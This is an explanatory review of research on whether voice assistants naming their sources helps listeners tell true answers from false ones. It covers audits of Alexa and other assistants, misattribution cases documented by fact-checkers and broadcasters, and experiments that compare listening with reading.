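# Does spoken source attribution help people judge what an AI tells them?

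## What can a spoken answer tell you about its source?

Spoken source attribution means saying aloud where a claim comes from, as a newsreader does with "police say" and a voice assistant does with "according to the health ministry". Voice assistants are programs that answer spoken questions in a synthetic voice, through a phone, a car or a smart speaker (a loudspeaker with a microphone and often no screen). Most of what they tell people about the world comes from other sources, such as news sites, government pages and the text used to train the underlying model. An AI-relayed claim is one that an AI system passes on from another source, named or unnamed. Psychologists and communication researchers want to know whether spoken attribution helps listeners believe true claims and doubt false ones. Few experiments test this directly in speech, so much of the evidence comes from written text,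 and some of it does not involve AI.

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, compared a smart speaker with a search engine using several questions, including how to stop a nosebleed. A search engine might show the advice to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose for ten minutes, along with the name of the health ministry's site, its logo, its web address and a title that links to the page. A smart speaker gives the same advice in one sentence: "According to the health ministry, you should lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for ten minutes." The listener hears only the ministry's name, and so has much less information for judging the source.

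### What drops out between screen and voice

According to Google's guide to its search page, an ordinary text result includes a small site icon, the site's name, a readable web address, a title link and a snippet of the text. A spoken answer includes only the snippet and, if the designers choose, the site's name.

In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) had 2,684 people judge pairs of live websites, and 46.1% of the comments mentioned the look of the design, more than any other feature. A spoken answer removes this cue. Design is a doubtful guide to accuracy, since a quack can hire a good designer, so listeners might even be better off without it. Losing the web address is more serious, because an address on a government's own domain is hard to get, while anyone can copy a ministry's logo in a minute.

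Smart speakers usually give only one result, as Gaiser and Utz point out, so listeners don't learn whether other sources agree. Someone looking at a page of search results can see, without opening any of them, that four sites recommend leaning forward for a nosebleed and one recommends tilting the head back.

Utz notes in an interview with the University of Tübingen that people can reread written text, which makes inconsistencies easier to find. A listener can ask to hear an answer again, but an assistant that generates a new answer each time may word it differently.

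Reading the whole results page aloud would restore some of this, but it works badly. In *Conversational Information Seeking*, a survey of research on search by conversation, Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2023) report that converting text results directly into audio worsened the experience and increased mental effort, although listeners could still identify the relevant results. Speech is sequential and transient, so listeners can't easily skim it and may be unsure whether they have covered the available information. People also preferred shorter spoken summaries for simple questions, so even a four- or five-word attribution takes up time that could go to the answer.

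Raman (2018), an engineer at Google, wrote that the company's assistant at the time handled news by reading out an excerpt and the name of the news organisation, and sending the links to the user's phone. The user can therefore still open and read the source, but on a different device, and may do so later or never.

### The assistant and the source it relays

An error in the sentence about the nosebleed could come from the ministry, if it wrote the advice, or from the assistant, which selected, shortened and spoke it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ministry's first-aid pages are right 99% of the time and the assistant reports them faithfully 80% of the time. If nearly all the misreports are wrong, the spoken claim has about a 79% chance of being right. A listener who is 99% confident in it because the assistant attributes it to the ministry has overlooked the chance that the assistant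 misreported the advice.

Gaiser and Utz build on the account of credibility judgments in Sundar's *The MAIN Model* (2008). MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four groups of "affordances", or things a technology lets people do. Affordances carry cues that trigger heuristics (rules of thumb such as "experts can be trusted"), which lead to judgments. Voice belongs under modality and may raise trust because it resembles human conversation. The apparent source belongs under agency. A ministry's name may trigger deference to authority, and when nobody names a source, users often treat the device itself as the source. The model is better at listing possible influences than at predicting which will be strongest. Sundar also reports several studies in which students rated text above audio, although the resemblance to conversation would suggest the opposite. The same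 cues can also lead to the same judgment whether a claim is true or false.

### Mentioned sources and inspectable ones

A spoken attribution is a phrase in a spoken answer that identifies the source of a claim, such as "according to the health ministry". Hedges such as "probably" and "I'm not sure, but" mark a claim as uncertain and don't require an outside source. An assistant can also mention a document, as in "the ministry's first-aid leaflet covers this", which implies that anyone could check it. Combining these can make an answer unclear. If an assistant says "according to the ministry, you should probably lean forward", the listener can't tell whether the ministry or the assistant is unsure.

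All of these are words from the same loudspeaker. An assistant that had made up the leaflet could utter exactly the sentence that an honest report of it would contain. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, who found attribution language in 31.9% of the written chatbot replies they studied and web addresses in only 1.33%, separate language that suggests evidence from evidence that a user can inspect. In their example, an assistant cites an agency's "official notice" for the claim that applications close on Friday. The phrase suggests that a notice exists, while a link to the notice would let the user read the date. (The link might still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, but then the user can find that out.)

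Some mentions of a source help a listener check a claim more than others. "Experts say" gives the listener nowhere in particular to look, "the health ministry says" narrows the search to one organisation, and the title of a leaflet narrows it to one document. Even with the title, the listener still has to find the leaflet and open it to check the claim.

### Believing more and judging better

Experimenters usually collect credibility ratings, in which people score how believable, accurate or trustworthy they find a claim, mostly on a seven-point scale. Gaiser and Utz asked people how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described each answer, from 1 (very badly) to 7 (very well), and averaged the three scores.

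A high belief rating is desirable only if the claim is true, so discernment matters more. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, define discernment for misinformation research as the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that naming a source raises the mean rating of accurate answers from 5.5 to 6.0 and that of inaccurate answers from 4.5 to 5.0. Discernment is still 1.0, but listeners now believe the false answers more than they did before. Guay and colleagues warn that researchers who test only false items can also mistake general distrust for success, because they would not see that an intervention had lowered belief in true news just as much.

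Calibration differs from discernment. It is how closely a person's confidence in claims matches how often those claims are true. If an assistant is right 60% of the time, someone who is 60% confident in every answer it gives is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured calibration and what they call discrimination, which is closely related to discernment. Their 301 participants read written answers from older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct. To measure discrimination, they paired correct answers with incorrect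 ones and counted how often the correct one had received the higher estimate. Guessing would score 50%. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59 to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 75 to 78%.

The same researchers also varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident, but people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (54%) than with a single line stating the answer and the model's confidence (57%). Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, much like someone who asks an assistant a question. Naming a ministry in a spoken answer could likewise raise trust without helping people judge accuracy.

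### When a cue can help

A cue helps when it is diagnostic, meaning that it appears more often with wrong claims than with right ones, or the reverse. How much it helps is a matter of arithmetic. Say that hearing a hedge lowers the chance that a listener accepts an answer by *h* percentage points. If only some of the wrong answers carry the hedge, acceptance of wrong answers falls on average by *h* times that share, and the same goes for right answers. Discernment, taken here as acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong ones, therefore improves by

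*h* × (share of wrong answers that carry the cue − share of right answers that carry it).

As an invented example, suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of an answer by *h* = 30 points and appears on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Acceptance of wrong answers then falls by 18 points and acceptance of right answers by 6, so discernment rises by 12 points. Listeners who began by accepting 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones would now accept 74% and 52%. If the same hedge instead appeared at random on 40% of all answers, both rates would fall by 12 points, and listeners would be more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

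A cue that raises acceptance, such as a respected name, can improve discernment only if it appears in a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. If an assistant opens every answer with "according to", the phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers, so it can't improve discernment, however much trust it creates. The name that follows might still help if answers that credit a ministry are right more often than answers that credit a lifestyle magazine.

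The formula assumes that the cue changes acceptance by the same amount for right and wrong answers. That assumption fails if a hedge prompts people to think harder or look up the answer, because acceptance should then fall more for wrong answers than for right ones. Even a randomly placed cue could help this way, though it would take people some extra effort.

Discernment also leaves out how common wrong answers are. Suppose the assistant is right 90 times in 100. With the same invented hedge, the listener rejects 5.4 more right answers (6% of 90) and 1.8 more wrong ones (18% of 10). That is three right answers rejected for each wrong one avoided, which is too many for pub-quiz facts but may be well worthwhile for drug doses. Guay and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how they weigh belief in a true item against belief in a false one.

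### From the loudspeaker to the decision

A cue can do any of this only if the assistant speaks it and the listener notices it. In *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, which is about websites, Fogg (2003) treats a feature's effect on credibility as the product of how likely people are to notice it and what they make of it. If either is zero, so is the effect. Fogg used this to explain why people in a telephone survey rated a site's privacy policy as important to its credibility, yet the policy had virtually no effect when Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues sent people to real sites. Almost nobody there noticed it. Researchers who ask listeners whether they care about sources should likewise expect them to say yes, even if they wouldn't notice a source when they heard one.

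The size of *h* depends on how many people notice the hedge. If the hedge lowers acceptance by 30 points among people who notice it, but half the audience misses it, the average drop is 15 points and the gain in discernment is 6 instead of 12.

A listener who notices the cue must then give it some weight. According to Sundar, the listener must have the cue in mind when judging the answer and readily recall the rule of thumb, and the rule must be relevant to the question. Naming "the health ministry" as the source has little effect on the judgment of someone who has never heard of it or thinks it has no expertise in nosebleeds.

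A person who hears advice about nosebleeds in March and has one in June needs to remember both the advice and what they were told about its source. Psychologists call memory for where a claim came from "source memory" and study it separately from memory for the claim itself.

Checking is optional and takes the most effort, but it is the only step that lets the listener stop relying on the assistant's word. In the arrangement Raman described, the listener picks up the phone, opens the article and looks for the sentence the assistant read out.

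## Do voice assistants say where their answers come from?

Two audits, from 2019 and 2021, counted the sources behind spoken answers. They covered assistants as they were before Amazon, Google and others rebuilt them around large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). Later voice tests have measured other things, so they don't update these counts.

### Counting sources in 2019 and 2021

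Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?*, asked Amazon's Alexa 1,112 spoken questions over two weeks in autumn 2019. Each evening they took the day's top 20 trending US Google searches and asked about each in four ways, such as "What happened to...?" and "Can you tell me about...?" They used software to turn the questions into speech, played them to an Echo Plus speaker, and transcribed the replies with other software.

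The researchers couldn't tell where the information came from in 60.4% of Alexa's 1,024 replies. Wikipedia supplied 18.6%, and a mixture of other sources, including Reuters, the film database IMDb and Amazon's own customers, supplied 6.4%. The rest were stock replies saying that Alexa couldn't find anything. Leaving those out, about 29% of the answers had an identifiable source. News organisations accounted for only 1.4% of all replies, or about 14.

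The sources varied with the wording of the question. "Can you tell me about" produced the fewest answers of unknown origin and the most from Wikipedia, while "What happened" produced the most from news organisations. Two people asking about the same politician could therefore hear different sources named, or one might hear none.

An answer could be useless even when its attribution was accurate. During the inquiry into President Trump, the researchers asked Alexa what was going on with the impeachment. It credited a Wikipedia article and read out a passage about calls for impeachment since George Washington's time.

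These figures are rough. When the researchers ran the topic names through the same speech and transcription software, only 77.1% were transcribed correctly, so the transcripts may also have missed some source names. The researchers presented the audit mainly as a demonstration of a method because Alexa was constantly changing.

In *Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants' Responses to Health-Related Questions*, Bérubé, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) found that assistants stated their sources far more often. They played 60 questions about six chronic conditions, such as "How long can I live with COPD?" (a lung disease), to Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. They tried each question on a smart speaker and on a device with a screen, for 120 attempts per company. A reply counted only if the assistant spoke the answer, so saying "Here is what I found" and showing results on a screen counted as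 a failure.

| Company | Spoken answers out of 120 | No stated source | Medical or government source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91 | 8 | 55 |
| Apple | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| Google | 114 | 0 | 84 |

Amazon gave a source for 91% of its answers and Google for all of them. But the experimenters took the sources from the user accounts linked to the speakers and from screenshots of the other devices, so the assistants may not have said them aloud. The figures are therefore probably an upper limit on spoken attribution. The subject may also explain part of the gap. Bérubé and colleagues drew most of their questions from the FAQ pages of health websites, where an assistant could find a settled answer with an organisation's name on it. An assistant is much less likely to find such an answer about a celebrity who has just started trending.

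### What the companies document now

OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new model handles the conversation, passes questions that need a web search to a second model, and speaks the result. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, counting those who only dictate. The announcement describes on-screen cards for weather, stocks and sports but doesn't mention sources. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI GPT-Live Brings Search Into ChatGPT Voice* noted that ChatGPT's written answers show links next to the text, but that OpenAI hadn't explained whether spoken answers name their sources, show them on the screen or omit them.

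OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* also doesn't settle whether ChatGPT says where its answers come from. As of November 2026, it says that replies appear as text in the chat while ChatGPT speaks them, and that users can review the conversation afterwards. It also warns that the transcript may not exactly match what ChatGPT said, so someone who scrolls back to find a ministry's name they half remember may not see the words they heard. The attribution could also drop out or change at any step as it passes from a web page to the searching model, then to the voice model, then into speech.

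Voice assistants now show more of the answer on screen. Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat* describes how OpenAI moved voice conversations into the ordinary chat window, with a demonstration that included a transcript, a map of bakeries and photos of pastries. This helps somewhat when a person is holding the phone, but people can also keep talking to ChatGPT while the phone is locked or while they are driving.

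Google is more explicit that sources appear on the screen. In Search Live, which lets people talk to its search engine, users hear an AI-generated answer and see web links on the phone, according to Google's *Have a real-time conversation with Live in Search*. The conversation continues if they switch to another app, and a button opens a transcript. Google's example is a question about keeping a linen dress from wrinkling in a suitcase, which people are likely to ask while packing, when they are probably not looking at the screen. For Search Live, Google describes only the links, not the spoken source names that Raman reported in 2018. There seems to be no public account of what Gemini Live, the voice mode of Google's chatbot, says about its sources.

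Amazon uses "grounding" for Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on language models. Grounding generally means that the model works from retrieved material as well as what it learned in training. Amazon publicly names the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post and others as partners, along with more than 200 further outlets. This list doesn't tell customers which outlet supplied the answer they have just heard, and Amazon doesn't make clear whether Alexa+ does. Alexa+ can also produce a podcast episode on request from those 200-odd publications, and a single "according to" could hardly credit every source used in an episode.

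Siri's current practice is just as unclear. The figures for it are still based on Bérubé and colleagues' 25 answers from 2021, and Siri on an iPhone may behave very differently today.

Someone could settle most of this by asking the assistants a few hundred questions and recording their answers. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) came close to doing so in *Risky AI*. Working for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, they tested ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+ by voice on 20 false claims. For each claim, they asked whether it was true, asked a leading question that assumed it was, and asked for a script presenting it as fact. Gemini Live repeated the falsehood in 14 of 60 tests, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Alexa+ in none. Most of these failures came from the requests for a script. On the other 40 prompts, Gemini Live and ChatGPT Voice each failed only three to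 five times.

The NewsGuard team scored whether the answers were false, but not whether they named a source. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos recorded sources and relevance but not accuracy. To find out whether a spoken attribution helps distinguish accurate answers from false ones, researchers would have to score the same answers for both attribution and accuracy.

### Whether the named source said it

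In October 2024 a reader told Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that Alexa had attributed a conspiracy theory to it. When the reader asked whether the recent northern lights were natural, Alexa began its reply with "From fullfact.org" and said that a research facility in Alaska had generated the lights. Full Fact had published that sentence only as a summary of the claim it was debunking. Its staff then asked Alexa more questions, and it cited Full Fact for other falsehoods, including that MPs could claim £50 for a breakfast and that the prime minister had announced a boycott of diplomatic relations with Israel.

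Full Fact's articles open with two boxes, one for the claim and one for the verdict. The charity's best guess was that Alexa had read out only the claim, although both boxes are tagged in a standard format so that search engines can tell them apart.

Later that month the charity found that Alexa had also credited false answers to other fact-checkers. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) lists four credited to the Australian Associated Press and one to VERA Files in the Philippines. Amazon replied that its system had pulled the statements out of context "a very small number of times" and that it had fixed them. Google Assistant made the same mistake about the northern lights when Full Fact asked it what fullfact.org said.

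The charity chose questions that matched published fact checks, and many of its tests produced a correct answer or no answer, so nobody can work out an error rate from them. The case does show that an assistant can quote a page word for word, name it correctly, and still reverse its meaning. The error was clearly the assistant's and not the source's. Listeners who trusted fact-checkers most had the most reason to believe these wrong answers, because the assistant named a fact-checker as the source.

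The best evidence on how often AI assistants name their sources comes from written answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries typed the same 30 questions about the news into the four assistants. Their 271 journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

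They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of the answers, more than with accuracy (20%) or missing context (14%). Sourcing problems covered answers with no source, sources that didn't support the claim, and wrong or unverifiable statements about sources. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

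Gemini's attribution problem is the most relevant to speech. In 54% of its answers, the journalists found phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with a link to a different outlet or no link to an article. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited CBC News several times, but none of its five links led to CBC. CBC's journalists could find the statements in their own coverage only in interviews with experts. A spoken answer would contain the same phrases without the links that revealed the mismatch.

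The 54% figure may not apply directly to voice assistants. It includes attributions that nobody could verify, some of which may have been true. The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism, which is what they were judging. Most importantly, every prompt began with an instruction that few people would give a smart speaker, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU suspects that this encouraged Gemini to mention the broadcaster whether or not it had used the broadcaster's material.

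The models have also changed since these tests. The BBC published its first round in February 2025. Between that round and this one, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Newer models may well do better, but the EBU was still citing the same 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news.

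### How an attribution fails

The simplest failure is to give no source. For example, Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children in a written answer to CBC without indicating where the names came from, although Putin's family life is largely a matter of rumour. A listener can in principle notice this kind of omission, because the answer they hear includes no source.

Some attributions are too vague to identify a source. In the NewsGuard test, Gemini Live introduced a false story about an American immigration agent with "Ongoing investigations have reportedly uncovered", which sounds like news but doesn't identify the investigators. An attribution can name a real source and still be vague. Gemini's written answer to the BBC about bird flu cited the consensus of "BBC News and other health authorities", which presents a broadcaster that reports on experts as a health authority.

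An attribution to a real source sounds correct even when the source doesn't support the claim. Perplexity cited a report by Tagesschau, a German news programme, as describing Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the report contained no such description. In a case from Georgia, Perplexity found nothing on the public broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that according to the broadcaster he hadn't. In Full Fact's northern lights case, the source contradicted the claim.

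In the EBU study, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible links to pages that had never existed, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. A reader who clicks such a link gets an error page, but a listener who hears the title of an invented report gets no such signal and, if a search for it fails, may assume they misheard the name.

An accurate attribution can also mislead if the source is a poor one for the question. Radio France found that Gemini had used a satirical broadcast as evidence about Musk's salute, naming the station but not mentioning the satire. When Full Fact asked Alexa whether Apple had said it would remove the messaging app Telegram from iPhones, Alexa named a website and said Apple had already done so. That answer may have come from a 2018 article, which a reader would have recognised as old from its date.

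So listeners have some chance of noticing by ear that a source is missing or vague, but almost no chance of noticing that one is wrong or invented. If the EBU is right about Gemini, asking it for particular sources was enough to make it name them without sourcing to support the attribution, and requiring every spoken answer to credit a source could have the same effect.

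## Do people spot errors less well when they listen?

Listeners who can't check a source may still notice when an answer contradicts itself or something they already know. In the experiments that compare listening and reading most directly, people were worse at this when they heard an answer than when they read the same words. Researchers use the term "modality effect" for a difference in judgment that comes from hearing a message instead of reading it. The effect matters for attribution because listeners who miss the errors in an answer have little to judge it by except their opinion of the assistant and what the assistant says about its source.

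### The same answers from Alexa, ChatGPT and Wikipedia

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, ran two experiments with 1,222 people in the UK, after registering their predictions and planned analyses. Participants got answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers on what looked like Wikipedia pages. Another watched screen recordings in which ChatGPT seemed to type them out, and a third watched videos in which someone asked Alexa the questions and it spoke the answers. The content was the same in all three groups.

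Half of the answers each participant got were accurate, and the researchers planted two to four errors in each of the others. Some were factual mistakes, and others were contradictions that people could catch without knowing anything about the subject. For example, the advice on meeting a wolf correctly recommended making loud noises, but claimed this would keep the wolf from noticing you. After each answer, participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was.

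The first experiment, in June 2023, had 556 participants and six questions. The second, in October 2023, used four of those questions with 666 participants, half of whom got versions with the brand names removed. The researchers dropped two questions, including one about the number of bones in the human body. In the first experiment, people in the Alexa and ChatGPT groups had rated the inaccurate answer to that question slightly higher than the accurate one, so dropping it made the second experiment a harder test of whether conversation reduces discernment.

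In both experiments people gave the spoken answers higher credibility ratings than the static text, and they were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Gaiser and Utz had also found weaker discernment by voice. The results for typed-out text were less consistent:

| Discernment | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice compared with static text | Worse by voice (*p* < 0.001) | Worse by voice (*p* = 0.008) |
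| Voice compared with typed-out text | Worse by voice (*p* = 0.02) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.665) |
| Typed-out text compared with static text | No clear difference (*p* = 0.212) | Worse when typed out (*p* = 0.029) |

(The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none.)

In the first experiment, the results for typed-out text resembled those for an encyclopedia page, and in the second they resembled those for Alexa. These findings may conflict less than they seem to. If typed-out text falls between the other two, which of them it differs from significantly will often depend on chance. Anderl and colleagues interpret the results this way, because they think reading helps people find errors and a conversational style hinders them, so a chatbot's text, which is both read and conversational, has both effects.

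The loss of discernment was modest. In the first experiment, the interaction between presentation and accuracy accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain, while accuracy alone accounted for 22%. In the second, the figures were about 2% and 6%.

Brand names made no detectable difference, so the results don't depend on what people think of Amazon or OpenAI. Participants said they trusted online encyclopedias more than voice assistants or chatbots, yet they found the same information less credible when it came from the encyclopedia. Evidently, people can distrust Alexa in general and still believe what it tells them.

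### Fleeting speech or a social partner?

One of the two main explanations for why listeners miss errors is that they can't look back at an earlier sentence as readers can. Utz gives the example of an answer about appendicitis that listed the most common symptoms and then said that about 80% of patients don't have the typical symptoms. To notice the contradiction, a listener has to remember the first sentence while the assistant keeps talking.

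The rival explanation is that a machine that converses seems like a social partner. People normally assume that someone who answers their question is trying to tell the truth, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quality. If they extend this assumption to an assistant, they may not look for errors in the first place. This explanation depends mainly on social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being.

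The two explanations make different predictions about text that a chatbot types out. If people miss errors because speech is fleeting, typed text should be about as easy to check as an encyclopedia page, since it stays on the screen. If they miss errors because they are in a conversation, it should be about as hard to check as speech. The first experiment fits the fleeting speech explanation better, and the second fits the conversation explanation better.

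Anderl and colleagues also asked participants, after the last answer, how easy the information had been to understand (its fluency), how much mental effort they had put in, how much they had felt they were interacting with an intelligent being, and how enjoyable they had found it. These are the average scores, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it:

| | Voice | Typed-out text | Static text |
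|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1–7) | 5.61 / 5.45 | 5.95 / 5.77 | 5.97 / 5.90 |
| Effort (0–100) | 86.9 / 77.5 | 85.1 / 75.2 | 85.9 / 72.8 |
| Social presence (1–7) | 3.41 / 3.26 | 3.72 / 3.53 | 2.49 / 2.56 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.60 / 4.32 | 4.96 / 4.99 | 5.24 / 4.53 |

Listeners found the answers harder to follow, as the fleeting-speech explanation predicts. But people who found the answers easy to follow also believed them more, so this difficulty should have made Alexa less believable than Wikipedia. Instead, Alexa was more believable. The researchers had also expected readers to process the answers more thoroughly, but reported effort didn't differ significantly between the groups. That counts somewhat against the fleeting-speech explanation, although effort is an imprecise measure, because someone can concentrate hard on a spoken answer and still forget an earlier sentence that contradicts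 the current one.

Social presence is a better explanation. It was higher for both Alexa and ChatGPT than for the encyclopedia, and people who felt more of it believed the answers more. But it can't explain why discernment was worse with Alexa than with ChatGPT in the first experiment, because ChatGPT's text scored slightly higher than Alexa's voice (the difference wasn't significant).

In both experiments, people enjoyed Alexa less than typed-out text, although the researchers had expected them to enjoy the conversational versions more and believe them more as a result. People who enjoyed the answers did believe them more. Listeners also found Alexa harder to follow. When the researchers adjusted for fluency and enjoyment, the voice's credibility advantage over typed-out text grew, so something else made up for Alexa's disadvantages on both.

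These analyses can't show what that was because, as Anderl and colleagues stress, they are correlational. They also predict how much people believed the answers overall, not how well they separated accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so whatever raised belief may not have made people miss errors. The researchers suggest testing the explanations by experiment, for instance by making the voice sound more mechanical or by reminding readers of the static text that people wrote it.

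### Taking sound and conversation apart

People judge a written chat less well than a written article, according to Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, so the fleeting nature of speech can't be the whole problem. The researchers showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts as still images, which everyone could reread. Two of the texts were true, including one that said vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted urine therapy and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each participant saw all four texts in a single format, either online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

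| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

(The gap for the article comes from unrounded scores.)

The format barely changed how credible people found the true texts. They found the false texts more credible as a chat, which cut the gap between true and false nearly in half, and more credible still as a forum post, so the effect isn't specific to AI. People who often used language models were taken in as much as people who rarely used them.

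The formats differed in more than how conversational they were. The forum's false texts may have done so well because the posts carried a username that suggested health expertise, which is a kind of source cue. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the chat had no images. With only four texts, one unusual text could also have shifted the averages a good deal. Even so, the study makes it hard to blame sound alone when people judge Alexa less well than Wikipedia, because Alexa is also more conversational.

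Cohn and colleagues ran the converse test in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), adding a voice while leaving the text on the screen. They had 2,165 American adults click to put 20 prepared questions to a simulated chatbot. Some participants only saw the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them out. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the chatbot as more humanlike. Since they could still reread everything, this favours the social explanation, at least for belief. The researchers didn't vary whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether the voice also made errors harder to spot.

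The voice did not affect how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, and overall it did not affect whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere.

The same experiment varied whether answers began with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". With "I", answers about medications seemed more accurate and less risky to rely on, while answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. The wording didn't make the chatbot seem more humanlike. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggests an expert when the topic is medications and a mere opinion when it is careers. Banning "I" to reduce misplaced trust would therefore have different effects depending on the topic.

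### Voices, feelings and accents

Hearing information may also make people feel better about it. In *Language modality influences risk perception*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) reported three experiments with 984 people, none of which involved AI. Participants read or heard about the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, such as vaccine strips, and rated their risks and benefits on nine-point scales. In the first experiment, listeners rated the benefits 2.37 points higher than the risks, while readers rated them 1.62 points higher. In the second, the difference was 2.03 points for listeners and 1.50 for readers.

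Listeners also felt more positively about the technologies, which partly explained the difference. In the third experiment, the effect appeared for new technologies but not for familiar ones (nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food). People often ask voice assistants about things they don't yet have a view on, and Geipel and colleagues found that speech mattered for such topics.

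Their design also weakens one version of the social explanation. In the first experiment both groups heard the same man read the instructions and saw his picture, so readers had met the speaker too. But readers heard a voice only during the instructions, while listeners heard one throughout. Geipel and colleagues also measured attitudes to risk, which can't be true or false as an answer about the Titanic can, so listeners who were more favourable weren't necessarily making a mistake.

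A voice's accent can affect listeners' judgment. In one experiment, 199 American students heard synthetic voices read out search answers, each only once. On a 100-point scale, they rated correct answers 12 points more accurate than less accurate ones when the voice was American, but only 8 points more when it was British. Students who seldom or never used voice assistants also found British-accented answers slightly more accurate and believable, while regular users didn't. The smaller gap for British voices appeared only in ratings of accuracy, not of believability or authenticity, so it could be a chance result among many comparisons.

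How human the voice sounds may matter more as synthetic speech improves. According to LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI*, a team led by Anuschka Schmitt found that the more natural and lifelike a voice is, the more people overestimate what the system can do. That finding is about how people judge the system, not particular claims, so someone could overestimate an assistant and still notice it contradicting itself about appendicitis.

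### When people are warier of a voice

People don't always find a voice more convincing than text. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo (2020) asked 180 people to imagine they wanted advice on which chocolate to buy for a dessert. A virtual assistant recommended an invented brand through a smart speaker, by voice on a phone, or as text on a phone. On a seven-point scale, people were most likely to follow the text (4.63) and least likely to follow the smart speaker (3.97).

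The voice on the phone scored 4.47, which wasn't significantly different from either of the others. This suggests the smart speaker put people off more than the sound of a voice did. Participants also worried more about security with the smart speaker than with the voice on the phone, perhaps because the idea of a microphone in the living room bothered them. Their opinion of the brand didn't depend on how they got the recommendation.

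These results are compatible with those of Anderl and colleagues, because taking advice on chocolate is different from judging a factual claim. A person can believe everything a smart speaker says about a brand and still not want to buy it on a machine's recommendation. Still, Voorveld and Araujo found that the voice was less persuasive, which is evidence against the view that voices are simply more persuasive.

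Conversation can make people more critical too. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024) compared conversations with ordinary digital media when some information about a product or service was missing. People who got the information through a conversation rated the product lower because of the gap and were more likely to remember that something had been withheld. This happened whether the conversation was a recorded phone call, a chat that unfolded on the screen or a written script.

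The social explanation may also account for this, although the two seem at first to conflict. People expect a conversational partner to be truthful, so they are slow to doubt what the partner says. They also expect the partner to tell them what they need to know, so they quickly notice when something is left out. If this explanation is right, an assistant that gives no source might arouse more suspicion than a web page that gives none. However, product details are very different from source names, and listeners would notice a missing source only if they expected one.

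### Overhearing an answer and asking for one

The main weakness of this research is that participants mostly overheard answers. The people in Anderl and colleagues' experiments watched someone else ask Alexa about hookah smoking and Slovenia, and may not have cared about either. The researchers expect a real conversation to strengthen the social effect, because people would feel the assistant's presence more. But it could also weaken the effect, because someone who asks about their own stomach pain has a reason to listen closely and can interrupt to ask what the assistant meant about the 80%.

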